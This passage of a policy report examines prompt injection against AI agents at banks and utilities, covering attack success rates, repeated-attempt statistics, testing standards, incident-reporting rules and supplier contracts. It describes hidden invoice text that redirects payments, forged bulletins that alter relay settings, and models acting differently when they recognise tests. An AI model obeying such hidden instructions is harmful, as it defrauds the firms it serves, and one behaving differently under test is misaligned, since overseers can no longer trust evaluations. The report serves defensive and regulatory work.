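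*Beyond Pattern Matching* attributes these results partly to what the attackers could see, such as the model's internal workings or exactly which texts a detector blocked. A fraudster wouldn't see inside the bank's filter, but could rent the same language model, build a rough copy of the agent and practise on it in private. The bank might then see only one hostile invoice, which had taken a thousand attempts to write.

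*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which an attacking agent tried to extract secrets from a model, using the model's responses to revise its approach over hundreds of rounds. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with their default safety settings on, leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later.

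The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are easier to protect this way than payments, because the program can be given the exact text to block. A payment system doesn't have a list of criminals' account numbers, but it can check whether the account number matches the one already on file, and a hidden paragraph can't affect that check.

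### Scores for the models of late 2026

The developers' own documents show further progress. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 give the results for its next models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers its October models, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-6 Sol.

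| Model | Published in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 2.0% success for attackers after 15 attempts; none in 129 browser scenarios |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7 October | Resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones |

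The gap between GPT-6 Sol's two scores matters for back-office work. Its developer has nearly eliminated failures on the direct test, but about one in 35 indirect attacks still succeeded.

These scores can't be ranked against each other, because the companies used different attacks and different ways of counting. A model can also improve on one test and get worse on another. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula concluded from the same document that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A bank that looked only at the Gray Swan result would have expected an improvement.

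### From one attempt to a thousand

A low success rate can still mean near-certain failure if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The table shows how quickly this chance grows at several rates. The last rate is invented, and the others come from the tests described above.

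| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect) | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A test with no successful attacks also leaves some doubt about how often attacks would succeed. Suppose testers send the payments agent 300 hostile invoices and it resists them all. If the true attack success rate were 1%, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials approximates this limit.

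By the same calculation, the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, if each scenario counts as one trial. Testers who sent 20 hostile invoices a week during a 12-week threat-led test would have 240 trials, and if none succeeded, the upper limit would be about 1.2%. If criminals then sent the bank 200 such invoices in a year, as in the earlier example, two or three could succeed without contradicting the test.

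In that example, a bank willing to lose 50,000 euros a year needed its defences to stop about 99.7% of attacks. To show this with 95% confidence, the bank would need roughly 1,150 trials with no failures. If one attack succeeded, the bank would need about 1,800 trials in all. Software can send that many test invoices in about a day, so a large bank could run enough trials without serious difficulty. It is harder to make the test attacks resemble the ones criminals will use.

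### Why these figures may not hold

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones aren't. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 and since replaced, in a test where the model operated a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, the first injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. From that rate, the formula would predict a 98% chance of at least one success within 20 attempts, but the measured figure was only 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

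Some scenarios were probably much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 36% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate for one attempt is 18%, but repeated attempts can never succeed in more than 50% of the scenarios. A bank would want to know which half its agent's use resembles. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, which suggests that the setting can affect the result as much as the model does.

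Defending an agent gets harder as attackers learn what works. The competition's attackers could reuse successful attacks, and for several models the number of successes began to climb faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. A single template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The 95% limit from a clean test applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it may no longer hold once attackers find a new template.

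The model may also change. From July to November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued at least seven new or updated models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Between those dates, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in October, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and, on 9 November, the models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A bank that tests once a year could use several models between tests, perhaps without knowing it.

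Small changes to a model can greatly change its test results, as a biology test shows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with some of its safeguards switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The repair worked, but a tester who had seen only one variant would have described the model quite wrongly.

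Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's reviewers found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a choice, in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5 transcripts from a general behavioural audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audit didn't measure injection, but a bank would still be wise to build its test invoices from real ones, with real supplier names and ordinary amounts, so that the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested.

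### The case for managed risk

Supporters of the existing rules can answer that no security test proves the absence of weaknesses. Banks still run websites even though a clean penetration test doesn't prove that a site is secure. DORA requires a bank to keep its risk within the tolerance it has set, and the British agency likewise wants firms to manage injection through careful design, building and operation.

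That is a good answer to anyone who demands proof, but it doesn't make an injection score equivalent to an ordinary security test. A bank that reports both to its board as the same kind of pass would mislead the board.

Testers can get a more durable result by assuming that the injection has already worked. They would make the payments agent request a transfer to a newly changed account, then see whether the payment system blocks it until someone confirms the change. The outcome wouldn't depend on the wording of a hidden paragraph or the version of the language model, so the bank would have to repeat the test when it changed the payment system, but not each time a supplier released a model. The European testing method already allows firms to help testers who get stuck, so starting from a successful injection would be a small extension of existing practice.

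Such a test is useful only if there is a control to test. The payments agent as first described has only a limit of 10,000 euros per payment, so the testers would confirm within minutes that the attack works. For risks that no such control covers, including a false amount on a genuine supplier's invoice, the bank would still depend on the model's injection rate.

### What a usable standard would specify

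A standard could make a pass mark depend less on the tester's choice of attacks by stating the attacker's budget. For the payments agent, it might give the testers two weeks, 2,000 attempts, a copy of the agent to practise on and full knowledge of its instructions. It would also have to let them adapt, because 2,000 rewordings of one failed idea test the agent far less thoroughly than 2,000 attempts by people who learn from each failure. A sensible starting point for the budget is the amount an attacker could steal, since a two-day test by one consultant provides little evidence about an agent that can lose 96,000 euros in a morning.

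The standard would then need to set a tolerated failure rate and define whether it applies to each attempt or to a series of attempts. If attempts were independent, a 2% chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts would mean a failure rate of only about 0.13% per attempt. The tolerated rate should also depend on how much damage a failure could do. An agent that files invoices could fail fairly often without much harm, while one that redirects money would need to meet a rate of roughly 0.3%, which the bank's tolerance of 50,000 euros implies.

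Last, the standard would need to say what triggers a retest. The obvious triggers are a new model version, new tools, new instructions and wider permissions. DORA already requires banks to test changes to their ICT systems, so much of this would only make an existing duty explicit. A newly published attack that works on the same model should also trigger a retest, even though nothing at the bank has changed. Because suppliers may not announce every update, the standard could also require retesting at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their competition results quarterly, which would give testers new attacks to use.

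For the maintenance agent, the same approach may show that testing can't justify the permission. Suppose a utility wants less than a 1% chance that any of 100 forged bulletins leads to an unauthorised session. Each bulletin's chance of success would have to be below about 0.01%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a successful attack, repeated every time the model changed. The utility could instead require an engineer to open each session, and test whether the workstation refuses when the agent tries to open one alone.

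## Whether an injected action must be reported as an incident

Some injections may get through however well a bank tests its agent. Supervisors need to know about them, partly so they can warn other banks whose agents use the same language model. European and US rules require firms to report serious incidents, sometimes within hours. But a firm can report an injected action only if it realises one has happened, and the payments agent's 12 transfers looked like routine work.

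### Finding the hostile cause

Suppose the real supplier complains four weeks after the attack. The payment system's log shows that the agent changed the account number, but not why. The agent may have misread a genuine invoice, an employee may have tampered with its instructions, or an outsider may have planted text.

To tell these explanations apart, the bank needs to know what the agent had read before it made the change. It would have to keep:

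- the invoice file as it arrived, because a printout wouldn't show white text on a white background
- the text that the software extracted from the file and sent to the model
- the agent's instructions and the exact version of the model at the time
- each request the agent made to a tool, with a reference number that also appears in the payment system

Storing the records is cheap, since 40,000 invoices a year at 50 kilobytes of text each take up about 2 gigabytes. Deciding how long to keep them is harder because they contain personal and commercial information. A bank that deleted them after two weeks would have none left when the supplier complained.

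The bank could check whether the hidden paragraph caused the change by running the invoice through a copy of the agent many times, with and without the paragraph. If the agent changed the account number in 30 of 50 runs with the paragraph and in none of 50 without it, the cause would be fairly clear. The test works best on the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then.

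Article 17 of DORA requires financial firms to record all ICT-related incidents and to identify and document their root causes. It doesn't specifically require them to keep the text an agent has read, so a bank could log every login and payment and still be unable to find the cause of an incident. According to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a March seminar, one industry speaker warned that firms may soon run large numbers of agents and would need inventories of them and monitoring that can detect suspicious behaviour.

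### Triggers and deadlines

Once a firm knows the cause, it has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. The table covers five sets of rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets DORA's thresholds, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets its deadlines. The three US federal bank agencies issued the 36-hour rule in 2021. CIP-008-6 applies to North American utilities until they adopt its successor, CIP-008-7.

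The last row covers the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a US law whose reporting duties are not yet in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November.

| Rules | What a firm must report | Deadlines | The loss of 96,000 euros |
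|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | A "major" incident, which affects critical services and either involves malicious, unauthorised access or meets two other thresholds | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it; intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within a month of the latest intermediate one | Open to argument |
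| NIS2, Article 23 | A "significant" incident, which causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware; fuller notice within 72 hours; final report a month after that notice | Not covered, because banks follow DORA |
| US 36-hour rule | An incident that materially disrupts a bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened | Almost certainly not reportable |
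| CIP-008-6 | A malicious act or suspicious event that compromises or disrupts important grid systems, or attempts to compromise them | 1 hour after the utility determines that this has happened; the end of the next day for attempts | Not covered |
| CIRCIA | A qualifying incident at a critical infrastructure firm; any ransom payment | 72 hours after the firm reasonably believes an incident has occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment | No duty yet |

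The short deadlines put little pressure on a firm to look for a hostile cause, because none of them applies to the time it takes to find one. Under DORA, a bank that classifies an incident as major more than 24 hours after learning of it has four hours from the classification to send the first notice. Suppose the Frankfurt bank treats the supplier's complaint as ordinary fraud, finds the hidden paragraph a week later, and classifies the incident at 11:00 on a Wednesday. It has until 15:00 to notify its supervisor. If it does so at 15:00, the intermediate report is due by 15:00 on Saturday, because banks don't get the weekend extension that some smaller firms do.

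### DORA's thresholds applied to the fraud

Article 3(8) of DORA defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. The fraud fits this definition fairly well, since the 12 payments were linked, nobody at the bank planned them, and the supplier's record now contained a false account number.

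To count as major under Article 8 of the European Commission's classification rules, an incident must have affected critical services. It must also either involve a certain kind of malicious access or meet at least two of the other thresholds, which concern customers and transactions, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data and cost.

The fraud loss alone is 4,000 euros below the cost threshold of 100,000 euros, but the bank has to add its other costs, including staff time, legal advice and forensic work, and it can't subtract any money it recovers. A few days of an outside investigator's time would probably take the total above the threshold. The threshold also covers costs that are "likely to exceed" 100,000 euros, so the bank can't wait until it knows the final total.

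The fraud probably also meets the duration threshold of 24 hours, measured from when the incident occurs until it is resolved. The attacker needed only three hours, but the false account number stayed in the supplier's record for four weeks. The bank could argue that the incident ended with the last payment, but this is hard to maintain because payment of the next genuine invoice would also have gone to the attacker.

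A third threshold depends on how the bank defines the affected service. If the agent makes 200 supplier payments a day, the 12 fraudulent ones are 6% of them, below the 10% limit for the number of transactions. Their total value of 96,000 euros would exceed a separate 10% limit for value if the average supplier payment were below 4,800 euros. Both shares would be tiny if the service were defined as all the bank's payments, including those it makes for customers.

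The fraud therefore probably meets two thresholds, and the harder question is whether it affected critical services. Article 6 gives three ways in which an incident can do so:

- It affects systems that support critical or important functions. Paying the bank's own suppliers may not be such a function. If the agent uses the same payment system as the bank's customers, a supervisor could say that the fraud affected that system, and the bank could answer that the system worked normally throughout.
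- It affects financial services that need a licence or that authorities supervise. This is unlikely, because the bank was paying its own bills.
- It is a "successful, malicious and unauthorised access" to the bank's systems.

If the third description fits, the other thresholds hardly matter. Under Article 9(5)(b), such access is enough by itself if it could lead to data losses, which include unauthorised changes to data. If a hidden paragraph caused an agent to divert a single payment of 500 euros, that could then be a major incident.

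### Two readings of "unauthorised access"

The attack was plainly malicious and successful. A bank that didn't want to report it would argue that there was no unauthorised access, because the attacker never logged in and the agent had permission for everything it did. The bank would also argue that there was no "intrusion into network or information systems", which is how Recital 5 of the classification rules describes the concern.

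The bank could add that the opposite reading would be too broad. If tricking somebody with valid permissions counts as gaining access to the bank's systems, then so does getting a clerk to pay a forged invoice. Every such fraud would be close to a major incident, whatever the amount, and the 100,000 euro threshold would lose most of its purpose.

A supervisor could reply that "unauthorised" refers to the attacker, not to the login account used. A thief who logs in with a stolen password also uses valid permissions, and that is generally considered unauthorised access. The bank never gave the invoice's author permission to change its records, yet that person chose the new bank account number that the agent entered.

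The supervisor can also reasonably reply that the agent, unlike a clerk, is part of the computer system, so text that controls the agent controls the bank's system directly. SQL injection is a close parallel, because the bank's program also acts on an outsider's text using the program's own permissions. Few people would deny that someone who altered a bank's records this way had gained unauthorised access.

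The comparison with SQL injection makes the supervisor's reading of "access" the better one, but the bank has a second defence that may be stronger. Article 3(10) of DORA defines a major incident as one with a high adverse impact on systems "that support critical or important functions". Recital 10 of the classification rules likewise treats malicious access as automatically major only when it reaches such systems. Article 6(c) doesn't repeat this limit, but it comes from a regulation that supplements DORA and can't extend DORA's definition. A bank could therefore accept that the attacker gained access and still argue that the accounts department's systems don't support critical or important functions.

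A cautious bank would probably report anyway. The European Commission's reporting rules let a firm reclassify an incident as non-major later, so an unnecessary first notice does it little harm.

### Changing one fact at a time

A thirteenth payment of 8,000 euros would bring the theft to 104,000 euros. Staff costs would then no longer matter, because the stolen money alone would exceed the threshold. But the theft would still meet only one threshold, and the incident would still have to affect critical services. If paying suppliers isn't critical and the attacker didn't gain "access", even a much larger theft might not be reportable.

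More would change if the hidden paragraph also made the agent email the attacker a list of 500 customers and their account numbers. The systems that hold customers' accounts very likely support critical functions, so the first test would no longer depend on the meaning of "access". The leak would probably meet the data threshold, because the bank would have failed in its legal duty to protect the information. Together with the cost or the duration, that would make the incident major. The EU's data protection law would also require the bank to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak was unlikely to put the customers at risk.

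If the agent had released customers' payments instead of suppliers', the fraud would have affected a service that needs a licence. Meeting the cost and duration thresholds would then be enough to make it a major incident.

A second attack could also affect whether the bank must report. Banks must check every month for recurring incidents and treat them as one if they happen at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause. Two thefts of 60,000 euros would then count as one incident of 120,000 euros, although the combined incident would still have to pass the critical services test. The bank would also have to know that hidden text caused both thefts. If it had recorded the first as ordinary supplier fraud, it would have no reason to connect them.

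An injection that the bank blocks does no harm, so it is normally at most a "significant cyber threat". Article 19(2) of DORA makes reporting such threats voluntary. Supervisors may therefore hear little about failed attempts, although those would give the earliest warning of a new kind of attack.

### The same loss outside DORA

The Ohio bank would have a simpler decision under the US 36-hour rule. The false account number damaged the integrity of its data, so the fraud would count as a computer-security incident. But the bank has to notify its regulator only if an incident materially disrupts its operations, its services to a material part of its customers, or a major line of business. Twelve false payments to a supplier would not cause any of these disruptions, so the bank would not have to notify its regulator.

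A leak of customer data might not disrupt operations either, but older guidance from the bank agencies calls for notice to the regulator after "unauthorized access to or use of" sensitive customer information. The words "or use of" make most of the European argument unnecessary, because the attacker would have used the information however it left the bank.

NIS2 sets no reporting threshold in euros for most sectors. If a Dutch utility lost 96,000 euros through the same kind of payments agent, it would have to judge whether the loss was serious enough to report, using any guidance from its national authority. The Commission has set a threshold for cloud companies and other digital providers, which must report direct losses above 500,000 euros or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. A loss of 96,000 euros would exceed that threshold only at a company with a yearly turnover below 1.92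 million euros.

CIRCIA may eventually cover both banks and utilities, but its scope is uncertain. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, and Mascellino reports that many commenters asked for a narrower one. The agency sought more views at town halls in June 2026. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) write in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the meetings may indicate how it will settle the main issues.

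### The maintenance agent under CIP-008

The grid rules fit an injected action better in one respect, because NERC defines a cyber security incident as a "malicious act or suspicious event" and doesn't require unauthorised access. A forged bulletin is a malicious act no matter whose account was used to open the session.

Suppose the agent opens a session on the engineering workstation at a major substation and raises the current at which a relay disconnects a line. This compromises a system the grid depends on, so the utility would have to notify the industry's information-sharing centre and the federal government within an hour of determining that the system was compromised. If the agent opened the session but changed nothing, the utility might class the event as an attempt, which it would have to report by the end of the next day. Each utility writes its own criteria for attempts, and criteria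 based on failed logins and network scans would miss a session that opened normally.

CIP-008 doesn't apply at a low-impact site, such as a small wind farm. CIP-003 imposes a lighter duty there, which covers incidents that compromise or disrupt a system but not attempts. If the agent only drafted a harmful update and an engineer rejected it, the utility would probably have nothing to report under either standard.

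The one-hour limit starts only when the utility itself determines that a reportable incident has occurred. An engineer who found the wrong relay setting three months later might reasonably assume a colleague had made a mistake. Only the bulletin would show why the agent had opened the session.

A Dutch utility would have a wider duty, because under NIS2 an incident can be significant if it is merely capable of causing severe disruption. The utility could have to report the wrong relay setting before any line had failed. The early warning, due within 24 hours, must state whether the utility suspects a malicious cause.

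A US utility may owe other reports. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that one incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

### What the first year of DORA reports shows

The best European evidence is the ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the first annual report of its kind. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm under DORA. More than 60% affected banks. A single failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports, so the total is not a count of separate events.

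Firms could choose more than one type for each incident. They classed 51% of incidents as system failures, 27% as external events, 18% as payment-related and 10% as cybersecurity-related. Of the cybersecurity incidents, a third involved floods of traffic meant to make a service unavailable, and 31% involved stealing or manipulating data, including identity theft. The report gives no figure for AI or prompt injection.

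The ESAs suggest that the low share of cybersecurity incidents may mean that firms' defences work. That is plausible for attacks that set off alarms or stop a service. The low share is much weaker evidence about injected actions, because a bank that mistook one for supplier fraud wouldn't have reported it as a cybersecurity incident and might not have reported it at all. The figures also leave out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified in 2025, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. Incidents whose causes are hard to find are probably more likely to have been left out.

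The cost data are also incomplete. Almost 40% of incidents had no reported costs, and for another 15% firms left the field empty. The ESAs think some firms may have wrongly left out staff time. If so, a bank that lost 96,000 euros might also underestimate its total costs and conclude that they were below the threshold.

"IT change" was the root cause of 38% of banks' major incidents in 2025, according to *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* (Tuominen, 2026). Tuominen, a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, says that processes and controls for such changes will be a key focus of supervision.

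Agents will probably add to this category, since each new model version, instruction or tool is a change that can go wrong. Better control of changes would help a bank whose agent starts misreading invoices after an update. It would help less against the hidden paragraph, which can work even when the bank has changed nothing. The 38% is therefore weak evidence of how common injection is.

### What the reporting forms can record

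The European Union's reporting form for DORA, set out in Implementing Regulation 2025/302, has no option for AI or prompt injection. A bank reporting the fraud would have to fit it into more general categories:

| Question on the form | Closest options | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | Cybersecurity-related; payment-related | Both fit, and the bank may choose both |
| Technique | Social engineering; data exfiltration and manipulation; other | The attacker deceived a program, not a person |
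| Root cause | Malicious actions: fraudulent actions | "Malicious actions" has no "other" option |
| Further detail on the cause | Identity and access management; insufficient software testing | Available only if the bank also blames its own processes |

Two banks hit by the same hidden paragraph could easily choose different options on the form, and a count of the options chosen would not show that the attacks were related. Each bank can explain the attack in free text, including how it began. For cybersecurity incidents, the form also asks for technical clues that may help to identify malicious activity, such as the content of an email. A bank could include the hidden paragraph there, which would help other banks more than any category would.

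CISA's updated form, announced on 9 November, isn't clearly better. According to Mascellino, respondents state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and the form describes the attacker's behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. None of the four categories is specific to AI. Under CIP-008, utilities describe the "attack vector", so a utility could simply write that a forged bulletin had misdirected its agent.

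The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 proposes a single point for reporting incidents, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run. A firm would report an incident once, and the system would pass the report to the authorities responsible under DORA, NIS2, the data protection law and some other EU laws. At the Eurofi seminar, one public representative welcomed simpler reporting because firms often report the same incident to several authorities in slightly different formats.

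In the same magazine as Tuominen, Commerzbank's chief financial officer, Carsten Schmitt, complains that the rules differ in their definitions, thresholds, templates, channels and timelines. The single reporting point would mainly address the differences in channels. If the payments agent leaked customer data, the bank could make one submission instead of two. The proposal would also require firms to report a data breach only when it is likely to put people at high risk, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72 to do so.

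The proposal would give the EU a reason to redesign its reporting forms. If the new forms included an option for "instructions hidden in content that an AI system read", supervisors could start counting these attacks. The proposal wouldn't change DORA's thresholds or settle whether an injected action is unauthorised access.

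## Whether supplier rules reach the model and the content it reads

An agent depends on companies that the bank or utility using it doesn't control. For example, the developer of its language model can alter how the agent behaves without changing anything the firm owns. Supplier rules deal with this dependence mainly through contracts. They specify which terms a firm should obtain, such as a right to audit the supplier, and hold the firm responsible if something still goes wrong. A contract can at least partly cover the model, but it can't bind outsiders whose content the agent reads, such as a stranger who sends an invoice.

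### The payments agent's supply chain

Suppose the bank in Frankfurt bought its payments agent from a software company. That company rents the language model from a developer and runs the agent on a large cloud provider's computers. The connectors, small programs that link the agent to tools such as email, came free from an open-source project.

| Link in the chain | Contract with the bank | What DORA provides |
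|---|---|---|
| Agent software company | Direct | Mandatory contract terms and an entry in the bank's register |
| Model developer | None; it supplies the software company | Terms passed down the chain, for critical or important functions only |
| Cloud host | None; it also supplies the software company | The same, plus direct EU oversight of the largest providers |
| Authors of the connectors | None | No contract terms; the bank must manage the risk itself |
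| Senders of invoices | None for ICT services | No duties for the sender |

The table would change if the bank obtained the agent differently. If the bank rented the model directly, the developer would owe the bank the terms in the first row. If the bank ran its own copy of a freely downloadable model, no supplier could change that copy, but the bank would have nobody to ask for injection test results or repairs.

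An annex to the European Supervisory Authorities' July statement suggests that firms enforce security standards across the whole supply chain, including open-source communities. It doesn't mention the people who write the documents a model reads.

### DORA's contract terms

DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis, as the law firm Katten explains in a paper on the first years of compliance. A hosted language model fits that definition. Under Article 28, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), a bank remains fully responsible for complying with DORA whatever it buys from others. It must also keep a register of its ICT service contracts, and Article 29 requires it to consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier.

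Article 30 sets the contract terms, which are stricter for services that support critical or important functions. According to ITLawCo's *Article 30 of DORA*, suppliers of these services must accept audits, take part in threat-led penetration tests and report material developments that could affect the service.

A new model version would clearly require notice only if it could affect what the supplier promised in the contract. Advisera's *Article 30* shows that the contract must contain precise "quantitative and qualitative performance targets", but the parties choose them. If the targets cover only uptime and response time, a new model could meet them even if it follows hidden instructions twice as often as the old one.

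The stricter terms may not apply to the payments agent, because paying the bank's own suppliers may not be a critical or important function. Katten points out that firms decide this themselves, so two banks can classify the same service differently.

The developer in this example is a subcontractor, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) is also relevant. It too applies only to critical or important functions. Before signing, the bank must check that the software company can identify its subcontractors, and that those subcontractors grant the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access and inspection as the software company does.

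The software company must also notify the bank of material changes to its subcontracting arrangements and wait until the bank approves them or lets the notice period expire without objecting. The contract may let the bank terminate if the company goes ahead despite an objection.

This would cover a switch from one developer to another. But if the same developer replaces its model with a newer one, the subcontracting arrangement is arguably unchanged, and the bank may have no right to object. The new model could affect the agent's resistance to injection as much as a change of developer would. The Commission deleted an article on monitoring the chain of subcontractors from an earlier draft, as Jones Day's *Uniform standards for ICT subcontracting in EU financial sector* (2025) notes.

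### Direct oversight of large providers

EU supervisors can also examine the most important suppliers directly. The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 critical providers, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It includes no specialist AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though Google and Microsoft develop their own models.

The European Supervisory Authorities started with the banks' own registers when choosing which ICT providers to designate as critical. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they then assessed each provider's systemic importance, its role in critical or important functions and how easily firms could replace it. This method may underestimate the importance of model developers. Katten reports that information on subcontractors is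 often hard to obtain, and a developer's role will look smaller if banks classify their agents' work as non-critical.

Specialist developers may join the list later. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also says the extension could happen eventually. A company can also volunteer to join. Article 58 of DORA requires the Commission to review the criteria by 17 January 2028.

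Designation would let an overseer request information from a model developer, inspect the developer and make recommendations. The overseer could ask how the developer tests for prompt injection and announces changes, and a single examination would benefit every bank that uses the model. The overseer wouldn't approve each version, and banks would remain responsible for their own agents.

DORA's power over American companies may also be weak. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Until developers are on the list, supervisors might learn something about them indirectly by assessing how designated providers handle subcontracting, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers*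 (2025) suggests.

Britain's regime is newer and narrower. Since 13 July 2026, British regulators have overseen four critical third parties: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says oversight covers only the resilience of the services these companies provide to UK financial firms. The Treasury can add others, and the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says the law sets no limit on the number.

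The regime mainly addresses disruption that spreads through the financial system. An action caused by prompt injection does not disrupt service, because the model still answers every request on time.

### US banks and grid utilities

The federal bank agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships applies to a bank's business arrangements with other companies, whatever they supply, so the April 2026 footnote that excluded agents from model risk guidance doesn't exclude the payments agent from the third-party guidance. It covers each stage of a relationship, from planning and background checks through the contract and monitoring to termination. Its suggested contract terms cover audits, subcontractors and notice of significant changes.

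Under the guidance, a bank with little bargaining power should still understand the risks it is accepting. The guidance isn't binding, but an examiner could use it to ask the Ohio bank why it signed a contract that lets the model change without notice.

The grid standard on suppliers, CIP-013, requires a utility to have a security plan for buying high- and medium-impact systems. The plan must cover, among other things, notice of vendors' security incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities and checks that software and patches are genuine. The standard doesn't govern contract terms or whether the vendor keeps to them.

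If the maintenance agent runs on a business server, the plan probably won't cover its model's developer. The plan does cover the relay manufacturer, so the supposed sender of a forged bulletin is at least a known supplier. But the plan's authenticity checks apply to software, and a bulletin that leads the agent to raise a relay's setting contains none. A utility could extend the checks to bulletins, though the standard doesn't require it to.

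### A new model under an old contract

BaFin warns that suppliers may change language models without announcing it. Neither DORA's change controls nor a CIP-010 baseline would reveal such an update, so a firm could be relying on test results for a model it no longer uses.

The usual remedy is version pinning, which means staying on a fixed version. This has limits even before the developer retires that version. The software company may control the setting instead of the bank, and the developer may change the filters around the model without giving the model a new version number.

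Pinning a model version to keep test results valid can also leave a bank easier to attack. On Gray Swan's prompt injection test, attackers succeeded almost three times as often against Claude Opus 4.8 as against its successor, Opus 5.

Plans for outages create a similar problem. The ECB recommends that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*. If the payments agent switched automatically to another developer's model, it might process invoices with a model nobody had tested. The bank should test both models or let the invoices wait, since paying most suppliers a day late does little harm.

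### A sender outside every contract

The person who wrote the hidden paragraph provides no ICT service, so the bank has no right under DORA to audit them and no contract to terminate. The American guidance covers more kinds of business relationship, but it doesn't cover a forger who imitates a genuine supplier, because the forger has no arrangement with the bank.

Contracts can still help indirectly. The bank could agree with its genuine suppliers that a change of account is valid only if they submit it through a portal and confirm it by phone. An invoice announcing a new account would then have no effect, whoever sent it. This term would belong in an ordinary purchasing contract, and DORA's chapter on ICT suppliers doesn't require it.

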